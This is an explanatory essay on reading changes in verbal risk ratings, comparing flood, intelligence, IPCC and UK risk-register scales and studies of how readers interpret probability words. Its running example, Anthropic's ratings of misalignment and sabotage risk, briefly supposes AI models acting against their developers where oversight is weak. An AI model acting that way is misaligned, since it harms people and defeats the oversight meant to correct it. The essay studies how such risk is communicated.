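# Reading and Writing Small Changes in Verbal Risk Ratings

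## What a verbal risk rating says and what can change in it

A verbal risk rating is a word or short phrase, such as "very low" or "likely", that an organization uses to state how large it judges a risk to be. Flood agencies, intelligence services, credit-rating firms and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish these ratings and sometimes change one by a single step. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is roughly the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions where they could do catastrophic damage. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But it also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, a line quoted in The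 Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A reader can't tell from the new word alone whether the risk doubled, grew twentyfold, or stayed the same while Anthropic became less sure of it.

### The parts of a complete risk statement

A rating is the short form of a longer statement, most of which the organization leaves out or prints somewhere else. The full statement has seven parts:

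- the event: what exactly would have to happen for the risk to come true
- the time span: how long the rater is watching for it
- the population or system covered: which people, places, machines or AI models the rating is about
- the safeguards assumed: which protections the rater took to be in place and working
- the likelihood: how probable the event is over that time span
- the severity: how much harm the event would do
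- the confidence: how firm the evidence for the judgment is

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over the outcomes. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $100 both have an expected harm of $10. Some verbal ratings grade likelihood alone, as England's flood ratings do, while others, such as Anthropic's August rating, grade expected harm. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, restates the company's formula as the probability that misalignment occurs, times the harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents.

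The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies it plans for, comes fairly close to giving a complete risk statement. Muncaster (2026), in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, describes a new entry for an attack that lets intruders take data from one or more commercial data centers. The government rates the attack "highly unlikely", its term for a likelihood of 5–25%, and its severity "moderate", which here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The Cabinet Office gives the time span separately, in its *Risk assessment methodology*, as two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. The percentage applies to one specified scenario, bad but plausible, rather than to attacks on data centers in general. Officials explained in guidance published by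 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that without one agreed kind of scenario, the government would be comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

The same list can be applied to an AI developer's rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It named the event (misaligned autonomous actions by a model that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe), the system (chiefly the model Claude Opus 4) and the date of the snapshot (summer 2025), and it took into account the safeguards that Anthropic had in place. That is better than most ratings do, but the time span is unclear. "Later" has no end date in the report's summary, so a catastrophe in 2026 and one in 2060 would both count. The label for the event has also changed. The chapter on it in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)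 is titled "Sabotage" in the February edition, while the matching chapter in the August edition is titled "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A careful reader would check that both chapters rate the same event before comparing the words.

### A flood rating for a town

Flood risk ratings are hard to compare when part of the rating is missing. An imaginary family moving to a town on an English river in 2018 looks up the flood risk and finds "low". In 2025 they look again and find "medium". They can't tell from those two words whether the town has become more dangerous.

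The Environment Agency, which assesses flood risk for England, attaches numbers to its ratings, but it does not use the same scale everywhere. Its *National assessment of flood and coastal erosion risk in England 2024* defines "very low" as a chance of flooding below 0.1% in any year, "low" as 0.1% to 1%, "medium" as 1% to 3.3%, and "high" as anything above that. *Flood zones and what they mean*, which sets out the scale for the agency's planning map, calls a yearly chance below 0.1% "low". A family that checked the public service one year and the planning map the next could therefore see "very low" become "low" when the risk had not changed. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency's *Likelihood of Flooding* ties "medium" to a yearly chance of 0.5%, which is "low" in England's national assessment.

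Suppose the family has the percentages but lacks one of the other parts.

If the ratings don't name the event, the family may be comparing two kinds of flood. The Environment Agency rates flooding from rivers and the sea separately from surface water flooding, which happens when rain overwhelms the drains. It counts about 2.4 million properties in areas at risk from rivers and the sea and 4.6 million in areas at risk from surface water. If the old rating was for river flooding and the new one is for surface water, the family can't tell from them whether either risk has changed.

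The time span matters more than people expect. A 1% chance of flooding each year sounds negligible, but over a 30-year mortgage the chance of at least one flood is about 26%. The family would also want to know whether the word describes the whole town or their street. The agency's latest assessment includes buildings put up since the previous one, so if the town has built on its flood plain, more homes are at risk even if the river hasn't changed.

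The rating can also change because of the river wall. The Environment Agency's national assessment takes the current condition of defenses into account, and the agency warns in notes to one of its datasets that water can go over a wall or that the wall can fail. If nobody recorded whether the assessors in 2018 assumed the wall was sound, the family cannot tell whether "medium" reflects a weaker wall or a more cautious assumption about the same wall.

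A "high" rating doesn't show how severe a flood would be, so it can mean a wet carpet or a ruined ground floor. Among properties in areas at high risk from rivers and the sea, 44% would probably flood to a depth of 30 centimeters or more, compared with 17% for surface water. The agency was not confident enough to include groundwater in its new assessment because there were too many gaps in the evidence. It had earlier estimated that between 122,000 and 290,000 properties were at risk from groundwater.

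When the Environment Agency rebuilt its national assessment of flood risk, the number of properties in areas at high risk from rivers and the sea rose 88%, from 196,100 to 367,900, while the total at any level of risk from those sources fell slightly. The number in areas at risk from surface water rose by 43%, which the agency said was almost entirely due to better data, modeling and technology and did not reflect a real-world increase. The agency described the old and new assessments as not directly comparable. Someone who saw only the headline numbers would have mistaken the increases for a large rise in the actual risk of flooding. Defra, the government department responsible for flood policy, kept the new figures out of its running indicator until it could work out how to join the two series.

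### Order without distances

Ratings like these form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner was ahead of another but not by how much. When an organization publishes only the words, readers know that "low" is above "very low" but not how far above.

Numerical labels can hide the uneven spacing between ratings. The register's likelihood scores run from 1 to 5, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one below it, so moving from the middle of one band to the middle of the next means something like a fivefold increase in likelihood. A score of 4 therefore does not mean twice the likelihood of a score of 2, and averaging the scores of two risks gives a figure with no clear meaning. The flood bands are less regular, since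 their boundaries go up by a factor of ten and then by a factor of about three.

A rating can also change by a step because the assessment period changed, even if the hazard did not. The Cabinet Office has lengthened the period over which it assesses non-malicious risks to five years. A hazard with a steady 0.5% chance each year has just under a 1% chance of happening at least once in two years, which scores 2, and about a 2.5% chance in five years, which scores 3.

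Risk ratings use words mainly because the evidence doesn't support exact numbers. The argument in Anthropic's August report relies on verbal judgments, such as that one kind of misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the harm from another is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A final answer of 0.4% would be false precision, because it would suggest a measurement that nobody had made. Mowshowitz has the same worry about the company's formula. He accepts it as an accounting identity but doesn't see how anyone would measure the factors. Words are also quicker to read. Around 1.2 million people used the Environment Agency's public flood checker in a year, and most of them probably didn't want a probability distribution.

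Verbal ratings are also harder to prove wrong. Readers can check a percentage against how often the event happens, but almost any outcome is consistent with "low". Organizations benefit from this, though it would be unfair to assume they choose words for that reason.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how firm the evidence for that judgment is. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, an estimate supported by a great many past tosses. For an oddly shaped thumbtack that nobody has dropped before, the chance of landing point up is also, as a first guess, about 50%, but almost no evidence supports that estimate. Eight landings point up in ten drops should shift the thumbtack estimate a good deal, while eight heads in ten tosses should barely shift the coin estimate.

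A risk rating and the confidence in it can change separately. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident" than before in its assessment of AI that automates research and development. The change was in the evidence, since Axios reported that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' abilities. In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, but that was only one premise of their argument, and their summary gives no confidence level for the final "very low". The UK register uses a cruder method of showing doubt, which is to widen the range. Muncaster reports that it puts the likelihood of a mass digital outage anywhere from 1% to above 25%, and the impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.

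When an organization uses one word to convey both a risk and its confidence in the estimate, doubt about the estimate usually raises the rating of a small risk. Suppose an assessor has an argument that puts a yearly risk at 0.05%, but she thinks there is a one in five chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 3%. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 3%, or 0.64%, about thirteen times what the argument alone gives. Allowing for the chance that she is wrong moves the rating from "very low" to "low" on the Environment Agency's scale, even though she has found no new danger.

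### Six reasons for a one-step change

A revision is a published change from one verbal rating to another for the same named risk, and it can have six causes.

1. An incident: something happened, or came to light, that bears on how the system or its safeguards behave, such as a leak in a river wall that everyone had trusted.
2. A new object: the organization is now rating something else under the old name, most often a newer AI model.
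3. Changed safeguards: somebody added, removed or weakened a protection, while the hazard behind it stayed the same.
4. Greater uncertainty: the assessor trusts the evidence less than before, though the best guess has not moved.
5. A scale change: the meaning of the words or the position of a threshold moved and the risk did not, as when Anthropic redrew its novel-weapons threshold from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.
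6. A restatement: the old rating was wrong on the day it came out, as Anthropic concluded about a February 2026 rating, separate from the misalignment one, after it found that its bioweapon filters had been off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

Several of these can occur between the same two reports, and the new word won't show which of them produced it. A risk can also change while its word stays the same. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. A table that recorded only "very low" would have shown no change.

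### Prior, evidence and updating

The prior is what a reader believes before the news arrives, and the news is the evidence. Updating is changing that belief by the right amount in response to the evidence. The example of a river wall is enough to show how this works.

Suppose 10 of every 100 walls of the same age and make as the town's have a hidden weakness. Before anyone inspects the town's wall, the chance that it is weak is 10%, which is called the prior. An inspector then finds a damp patch. Suppose 6 of the 10 weak walls have damp patches, as do 9 of the 90 sound ones. Then 15 of the 100 walls have a damp patch, and 6 of those 15, or 40%, are weak. A resident who thought the chance was 10% should now think it is 40%.

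The damp patch is informative because weak walls have one six times as often as sound walls do. If sound walls had them just as often, the inspector's finding would not be evidence that the wall is weak. The prior matters too. If only 1 wall in 100 had been weak, the same patch would have raised the resident's probability that the wall is weak to about 6%.

A revised rating can rest on evidence that some readers have already taken into account. Suppose the local paper printed a photograph of the damp patch in June, and the council raised its flood rating in August because of the patch. A resident who saw the photograph and raised her estimate of the flood risk from 10% to 40% in June should not raise it again in August unless the council knows something that the photograph did not show. Her neighbor, who missed the paper, first learns of the patch in August and should raise his estimate then.

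## Finding out what the words stand for

To work out how far a rating moved, a reader first needs to find the scale behind it. Some organizations publish a table that gives each word a band, or range of probabilities. Others publish only the words, and then even the people who agreed on a word may have meant different things by it.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year, and called an attack a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much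 lower odds.

Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Each gave different odds, ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

Suppose the agencies had issued a new estimate that June calling an attack "probable", and everyone took that word to mean 75%. The change would have been a large rise for the board member who had started at 20% and a slight fall for the one who had started at 80%. An outsider who asked only one board member what had changed would have missed the different answers that others would have given.

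Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a scale. They first listed 11 phrases and gave each one odds, but dropped that version because intelligence evidence is too rough to support 11 grades. Their second version started from the numbers and had only five bands, each with a margin, so that "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They also reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and allowed no adjectives before it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

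Kent eventually dropped the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave ordinary language a bogus precision. Other offices also used scales that conflicted with his. By his reckoning, photo interpreters wrote "possible" where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". An official who read their reports using Kent's chart would have judged the likelihood one step too low each time. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

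### Five scales and one probability

Several bodies have since published their own scales. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out its scale in the directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. NATO's scale is in *AJP-2.1*, its manual of intelligence procedures. A standards catalog lists the 2016 edition as inactive, so readers of recent NATO assessments should look for its successor. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses likelihood terms from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

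| Kent, 1964 | US (ICD 203) | NATO | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no term | almost no chance, 1–5% | no term | remote chance, above 0 to 5% | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| almost certainly not, 2–12% | very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, below 10% | highly unlikely, 10–20% | very unlikely, 0–10% |
| probably not, 20–40% | unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 10–40% | unlikely, 25–35% | unlikely, 0–33% |
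| chances about even, 40–60% | roughly even chance, 45–55% | even chance, 40–60% | realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| probable, 63–87% | likely, 55–80% | likely, 60–90% | likely or probable, 55–75% | likely, 66–100% |
| almost certain, 87–99% | very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, above 90% | highly likely, 80–90% | very likely, 90–100% |
| no term | almost certain, 95–99% | no term | almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | virtually certain, 99–100% |
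| **Word for 15%:** none | very unlikely | unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely |

Suppose five assessors all put the same event at 15%. The American would write "very unlikely", the British analyst "highly unlikely", and the NATO and IPCC assessors "unlikely". Kent would have no word for it, because 15% falls in the gap between his two lowest bands. Someone reading these reports over a year might conclude that the danger had changed, although all five assessors agreed.

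The same phrase can also stand for different probabilities on different scales. All five scales have a place for "unlikely" (Kent listed it as a synonym of "probably not"), but only probabilities between 25% and 33% count as "unlikely" on all of them. "Highly unlikely" means below 10% in a NATO assessment and roughly 10% to 20% in a British one, so the two ranges don't overlap. But Britain's National Risk Register uses the phrase for 5–25%.

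The American scale also has a second set of terms for the same bands. "Highly improbable" and "very unlikely" both cover 5–20%, so if one report calls an event "very unlikely" and the next calls it "highly improbable", the rating has not changed. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets and requires a disclaimer from those who do.

Another difference is that the American bands touch, so an analyst who estimates 20% could choose either of two words. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who estimates 22% has to round. The UK government describes the yardstick's figures as approximate.

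### Bands inside other bands

Unlike the other scales, the IPCC scale has bands that overlap on purpose. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so it includes "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%). At the low end, an event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely" at the same time. Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy", so 65% would not clearly fall outside "likely".

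The overlap matters when a term changes. On the American scale, a judgment that goes from "likely" to "very likely" has crossed 80%. On the IPCC scale, the best estimate might have been 92% both times, if the authors could at first support only the claim that the probability was above 66%. In that case the evidence has improved but the best estimate hasn't changed.

An IPCC "likely" usually leans toward the lower part of its range, because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to pick the most informative wording. An author who could support "very likely" should have written it. But this reading is an inference about the author's habits, and the definition alone doesn't guarantee it. When the evidence allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, to any of the words.

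### What the bodies mean by confidence

Most of these bodies grade confidence separately from likelihood, and they do it less precisely.

IPCC authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they grade the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two grades, which have nine possible combinations, to choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". There is no fixed rule for this choice, so two author teams with the same evidence and the same agreement could assign different levels, although more evidence and more agreement should raise the level.

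Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. If a chapter's authors have "low confidence" that droughts in some region will get longer, they mean that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree. They might still think longer droughts are more likely than not. The warning is easy to miss because other organizations also use "very low" and "low" to rate risks.

When IPCC authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, the convention is that their confidence is high or very high. A reader who doesn't know the convention might take the missing level as doubt. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the IPCC's system inconsistently and that its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) are hard to tell apart.

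Intelligence reports usually rate confidence as high, moderate or low. NATO ties "high" to good information from several kinds of collection, "moderate" to evidence that is open to more than one interpretation or lacks corroboration, and "low" to fragments or dubious sources. The British version also takes into account how carefully the analysts examined the information and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. According to the UK government, a confidence rating can help explain how susceptible a judgment is to change. This is useful to readers who follow revisions, because they should not be surprised if a low-confidence rating moves a step six months later.

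For years, American intelligence agencies had no common definition of their confidence levels, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University that ODNI released in 2024. The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required the agencies to express their uncertainty properly, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to state a level of confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low and then disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to the quality of sources, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them.

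Senior officials complained that they couldn't follow assessments that put likelihood and confidence in one sentence. ICD 203 has banned that combination since 2015. The confusion continued, and the 2019 paper describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most reports. If analysts assign "moderate" out of habit, readers learn very little from it.

The paper also questions how separate likelihood and confidence are. It calls it nonsensical for an analyst to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then add that she has low confidence in this. That seems right, because poor evidence can't support near-certainty. A likelihood in the middle of the scale can easily be held with low confidence, as with the untested thumbtack at 50%, but one near either end much less easily. A "very low" risk of catastrophe held with low confidence has the same problem, unless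 the rating rests mostly on a low base rate.

### Below one percent

These scales give little help with the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. Suppose one danger has a 0.5% chance of happening and another has a 0.005% chance. The first is a hundred times more likely, but the IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely", British intelligence would call both a "remote chance", and NATO would call both "highly unlikely", a phrase it would also use for 9%. The American scale starts at 1%, so strictly speaking it covers neither. Kent's scale doesn't cover them either, because it leaves a gap between 2% and "impossibility".

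If the danger would kill 100 million people, the expected number of deaths is 500,000 at a probability of 0.5% and 5,000 at 0.005%. An assessor could revise her estimate from one probability to the other without changing the word she uses for the risk.

The designers of these scales had reasons for stopping where they did. Few intelligence analysts could defend a distinction between one in 200 and one in 20,000, and Kent treated a 5% chance as worth worrying about. He pointed out that writing that Fidel Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane still left an "appreciable" chance that he would. England's flood ratings and the UK's risk register do draw boundaries below 1%. The IPCC handles the extremes by asking authors to report numbers where they can.

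### The words an AI developer uses

Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The summary of findings has no probability or range beside any of the ratings:

- sabotage by a model inside an organization that relies on it: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research and development that upsets the balance of power or gets out of control: "very low"
- help for individuals or small groups with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
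- help for better-resourced groups with new kinds of such weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

The order is probably "very low", then "very low but not negligible", then "low", but I'm guessing from ordinary English. Taken literally, this order would suggest that the automated research risk is negligible, and the summary doesn't go that far. The last rating also combines the size of the risk with doubt about it, without a separate confidence level, so it is hard to tell whether the risk ranks above the others because Anthropic thought it was larger or was less sure about it.

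In the same summary, "low" also has a broader meaning. Below the table of ratings, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", which covers all four risks, including those it had just rated "very low". A reader who remembered only that sentence could have thought nothing had changed when the company raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August.

The opening of the sabotage chapter comes closest to a definition. In it, Anthropic gave two examples of how likely the harm would be under different conditions. If its models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work, and people closely reviewed everything they did, it would consider the harm "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, the harm would be "highly plausible". These examples help because they tie likelihood to what the models can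 do and how closely people watch them, both of which an outsider can partly observe. But the wide range between them has no word assigned to it, and both examples describe likelihood, while the overall rating describes risk.

Anthropic gave priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more. How many percentage points that adds depends on the starting probability, which the footnote doesn't give. If the chance of catastrophe were otherwise 2%, a 50% increase would bring it to 3%, adding one percentage point. If it were otherwise 0.1%, the same increase would add 0.05 points. The figure also describes how severe successful sabotage would be rather than how likely sabotage is, so readers can't use it to turn "very low" into a probability.

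On England's flood scale, "very low" stands for a numerical yearly chance of flooding. Anthropic's rating grades expected harm, so nothing supports using the flood figure to interpret it.

### What to look up before comparing two ratings

A reader who has the two ratings, and knows that they describe the same event over the same time span, should look up the following:

1. Find the published scale, and check which edition was in force on each date. An old rating needs the old table.
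2. Check whether the assessor had to use that scale. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA, expects analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other wording. Without such a rule, the word may be ordinary English that happens to match a term in the table.
3. Find out what the word grades. "Low" can describe a likelihood, an expected harm or the firmness of the evidence.
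4. Look at how the bands meet. If they overlap, a new word may only mean a narrower range. If two words share a band, a change between them means nothing.
5. Look at the bottom band. If it runs down to zero, the risk could change a hundredfold without a new word.
6. Look for the confidence level and the criteria behind it, and for any convention about what it means to leave it out.
7. Check whether the rating covers the organization's own contribution or the total risk. Anthropic's method considers both what its systems add to the risk from other developers and what the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does.
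8. If there are no numbers, collect the nearest substitutes, such as worked examples, footnotes on severity and other risks that the same assessor rated with the same word. Use them to place the rating roughly, and don't convert them into a percentage.

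## How readers turn the words, and changes in them, into numbers

Even when a scale has been published, many people who read "unlikely" in a report go by their own sense of the word, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how far that sense is from the official one. They usually show people a sentence from a real report and ask what probability the authors had in mind, often requesting a lowest and a highest figure as well as a best guess. In a smaller group of experiments, on revisions, people see an old forecast and a new one, and the researchers ask what they expect next or how worried they would be.

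The numbers people attach to a word vary more between readers than within one reader. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may regularly take "likely" to mean at least 50% while another takes it to mean at least 75%. Some studies dispute that people are so consistent, because the same person can read a word differently in a different context. But if people are roughly consistent, a reader can correctly notice that a rating has gone up while being badly wrong about the numbers meant by the old and new ratings.

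### Climate forecasts and the pull toward 50%

Much of the best-known work uses sentences from IPCC reports, such as the forecast that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published one such experiment in 2009, in which one group read the sentences alone, another could look up the IPCC's table of terms, and another saw the numbers printed next to the words. The last group's interpretations came closest to the IPCC's meanings.

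The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) summarises this research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Readers' numbers agreed poorly with the IPCC's, and having the table helped only slightly. Their numbers were too low for terms meaning a high probability and too high for terms meaning a low one. The numbers they gave for different terms overlapped a good deal, and some readers ranked the terms in a different order from the IPCC's.

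*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey by Budescu's group in which participants' average best guess was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", although two-thirds of them could look up the IPCC's scale. On that scale, "unlikely" stops at 33% and "likely" starts at 66%. A change from one word to the other is therefore at least 33 points by the IPCC's definition, but about ten points by these averages.

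Averaging alone produces some of this pull. Suppose nine readers take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and a tenth misreads the sentence and answers 90%. The average is 13.5%, although nobody thinks the term means that. A mistaken answer for a low term can be far too high but not far too low, so mistakes raise the average for low terms and, for the same reason, lower it for high ones.

Budescu's group later repeated the work in 24 countries with more than 11,000 respondents. Some participants were given a link to the IPCC's table, and others saw the numbers in brackets. 27% of best guesses fell inside the IPCC's band with the link, compared with 40% with the brackets. Participants clicked the link only about one time in eight.

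Forty percent is still low, and the IPCC's scale may be part of the reason. Its bands overlap, so a reader who sees "likely (>66%)" may not know whether the band ends at 90% or 100%. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers were less drawn to the middle when the text gave both ends of the band, as in "66–100%".

### Four ways to show the American scale

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American intelligence scale, ICD 203, whose bands don't overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, and gave everyone the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". The researchers assigned people at random to one of four formats:

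- the words alone
- the words, with a link to the full table
- the words, with a pop-up that showed the numbers when the reader moved the mouse over the term
- the words, with the numbers in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)"

The main measure was how much a reader's range overlapped the official band. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, and the official band is 5–20%. The two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15, and together they span the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

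Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalizes people for being precise. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely inside the official 55–80%, yet she scores only 60% because her range covers 15 of the band's 25 points. Mandel and Irwin reanalyzed the same answers and measured the share of each reader's range that lay inside the official band, which gives her 100%. They also dropped 190 answers in which the lowest figure was above the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had reordered the figures.

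| Format | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best guesses inside the band (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure changes the scores a lot but barely affects how the formats rank. Brackets are best by a wide margin, and the link and the pop-up are only slightly better than no aid.

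The link and the pop-up did worse than brackets mainly because many people didn't use them. Only 47% of the participants with the link opened the table at least once, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. About the same share used the pop-up, although the instructions pointed it out. Looking helped, but among people who used the link or the pop-up at least once, the overlap on Wintle and colleagues' measure was still only 44% and 49%, respectively, compared with 66% for brackets. Most organizations that publish a scale put it in an appendix or on a separate page, which is similar to the link condition.

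Readers disagreed most about the low terms. The standard deviation of best guesses, a measure of their spread, was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, and so get less practice at judging unlikely ones. This is a problem for risk ratings, which mostly use the low end of the scale.

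The pull toward 50% was also much weaker here than in the climate studies. Readers did set "almost no chance" too high and "almost certainly" too low. But on average they took "unlikely" to mean 29% and "likely" to mean 73%, both a little further from 50% than the midpoints of the official bands. The American scale may be easier to follow. The topic may matter too, since Budescu's group found that people's views on climate change affected how they read the IPCC's terms, while Wintle and colleagues found no link between political views and best guesses about intelligence reports. So a reader can't apply a standard correction for this pull.

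Mandel and Irwin point out a drawback of brackets. If an analyst writes that an attack next week is "likely (55–80%)", the range in brackets defines the word, but a policymaker could easily take it for the analyst's own estimate of this attack. The analyst might really think the chance is 75–85%, which straddles two bands, and have picked the more cautious word.

The worry about false precision may fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit in which analysts added figures such as "1/10" after "very unlikely". The analysts resisted at first, especially using percentages, but got used to it. Barnes, the official who ran the trial, reported that people paid more attention to the judgments.

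### Words, numbers or both

If brackets work because of the numbers in them, an organization could drop the words. Mandel and Irwin tested this in another experiment, using NATO's scale with 1,202 online participants.

Participants in Canada and the United States read about a crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. An imaginary analyst forecast the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die, in words ("unlikely"), in numbers ("10–40%") or in both. Everyone had seen NATO's list of terms beforehand, but some people in the words-only group had seen it without the numbers.

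With words alone, the median best guess was at or very near 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely". With numbers, people clearly told the two apart, and they did about equally well whether or not the words were included. In the words-only group, people who chose to review the scale again before answering improved, but they still did worse than people who had the numbers in the sentence.

Some of the pull toward the middle may come from people who answer "fifty-fifty" when they mean "no idea". About 11% of the people who saw only words gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest guesses, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspect that some people can't convert a probability word into a number at all. The respondents who gave 50% for all three guesses were no worse at arithmetic than the rest. When the researchers removed everyone who had answered about 50%, the median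 guesses for "unlikely" and "likely" fell inside NATO's bands.

The experiment undermines the idea that a stranger can get a usable number from "unlikely" or "likely" read alone. It doesn't prove that readers would miss a change from one to the other, since each participant saw only one of the two terms. Most people who saw both would surely know which was higher.

A word can also change how people judge the number next to it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on probability language, cites a study of a medical procedure that caused complications in 2 of every 1,000 patients. People rated the complications as worse when the text called this a "high risk" than when it called it a "low risk", even though they could see the figure. In another experiment, on the side effects of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risks far more when words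 such as "common" appeared beside the numbers than when they saw the numbers alone. The evidence on whether to keep the words is therefore mixed, but it consistently supports including the numbers.

### Scales built from readers' own usage

An organization that wants to keep its words could instead choose bands that match what people already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked American participants in the 24-country survey what each term meant to them outside any report, then placed the boundary between two neighboring terms at the point where participants were as likely to use one as the other.

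| Term | IPCC scale | Scale built from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |

Readers take "likely" to begin at 40%, which is below an even chance. If the IPCC replaces "likely" with "very likely", a reader who uses the right-hand column may think the probability has just passed 75%, when the IPCC means it has passed 90%.

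Ho and colleagues tested the new scale on British and Australian readers. About 43% of their best guesses fell inside the new bands, compared with 27% of British guesses for the IPCC's bands. The printed Australian figure for the IPCC's bands is 25%, but it lies outside its confidence interval, so it may be a typing error. The comparison favoured the IPCC's scale, because participants could consult its table while they answered. Still, more than half of the guesses missed the new bands, which the researchers had designed around ordinary usage. No set of bands can stop readers from disagreeing about what the words mean.

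The same researchers then used 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to build a scale and 27 British analysts to check it. On the official American scale, a "remote chance" is 1–5%. The probability that analysts thought best fitted the phrase averaged 28% among the Canadians and 17% among the British. The Canadians put "very unlikely" at about 26%, so a change from "remote chance" to "very unlikely" would have meant almost no change to them, although it is a full step up on the American scale.

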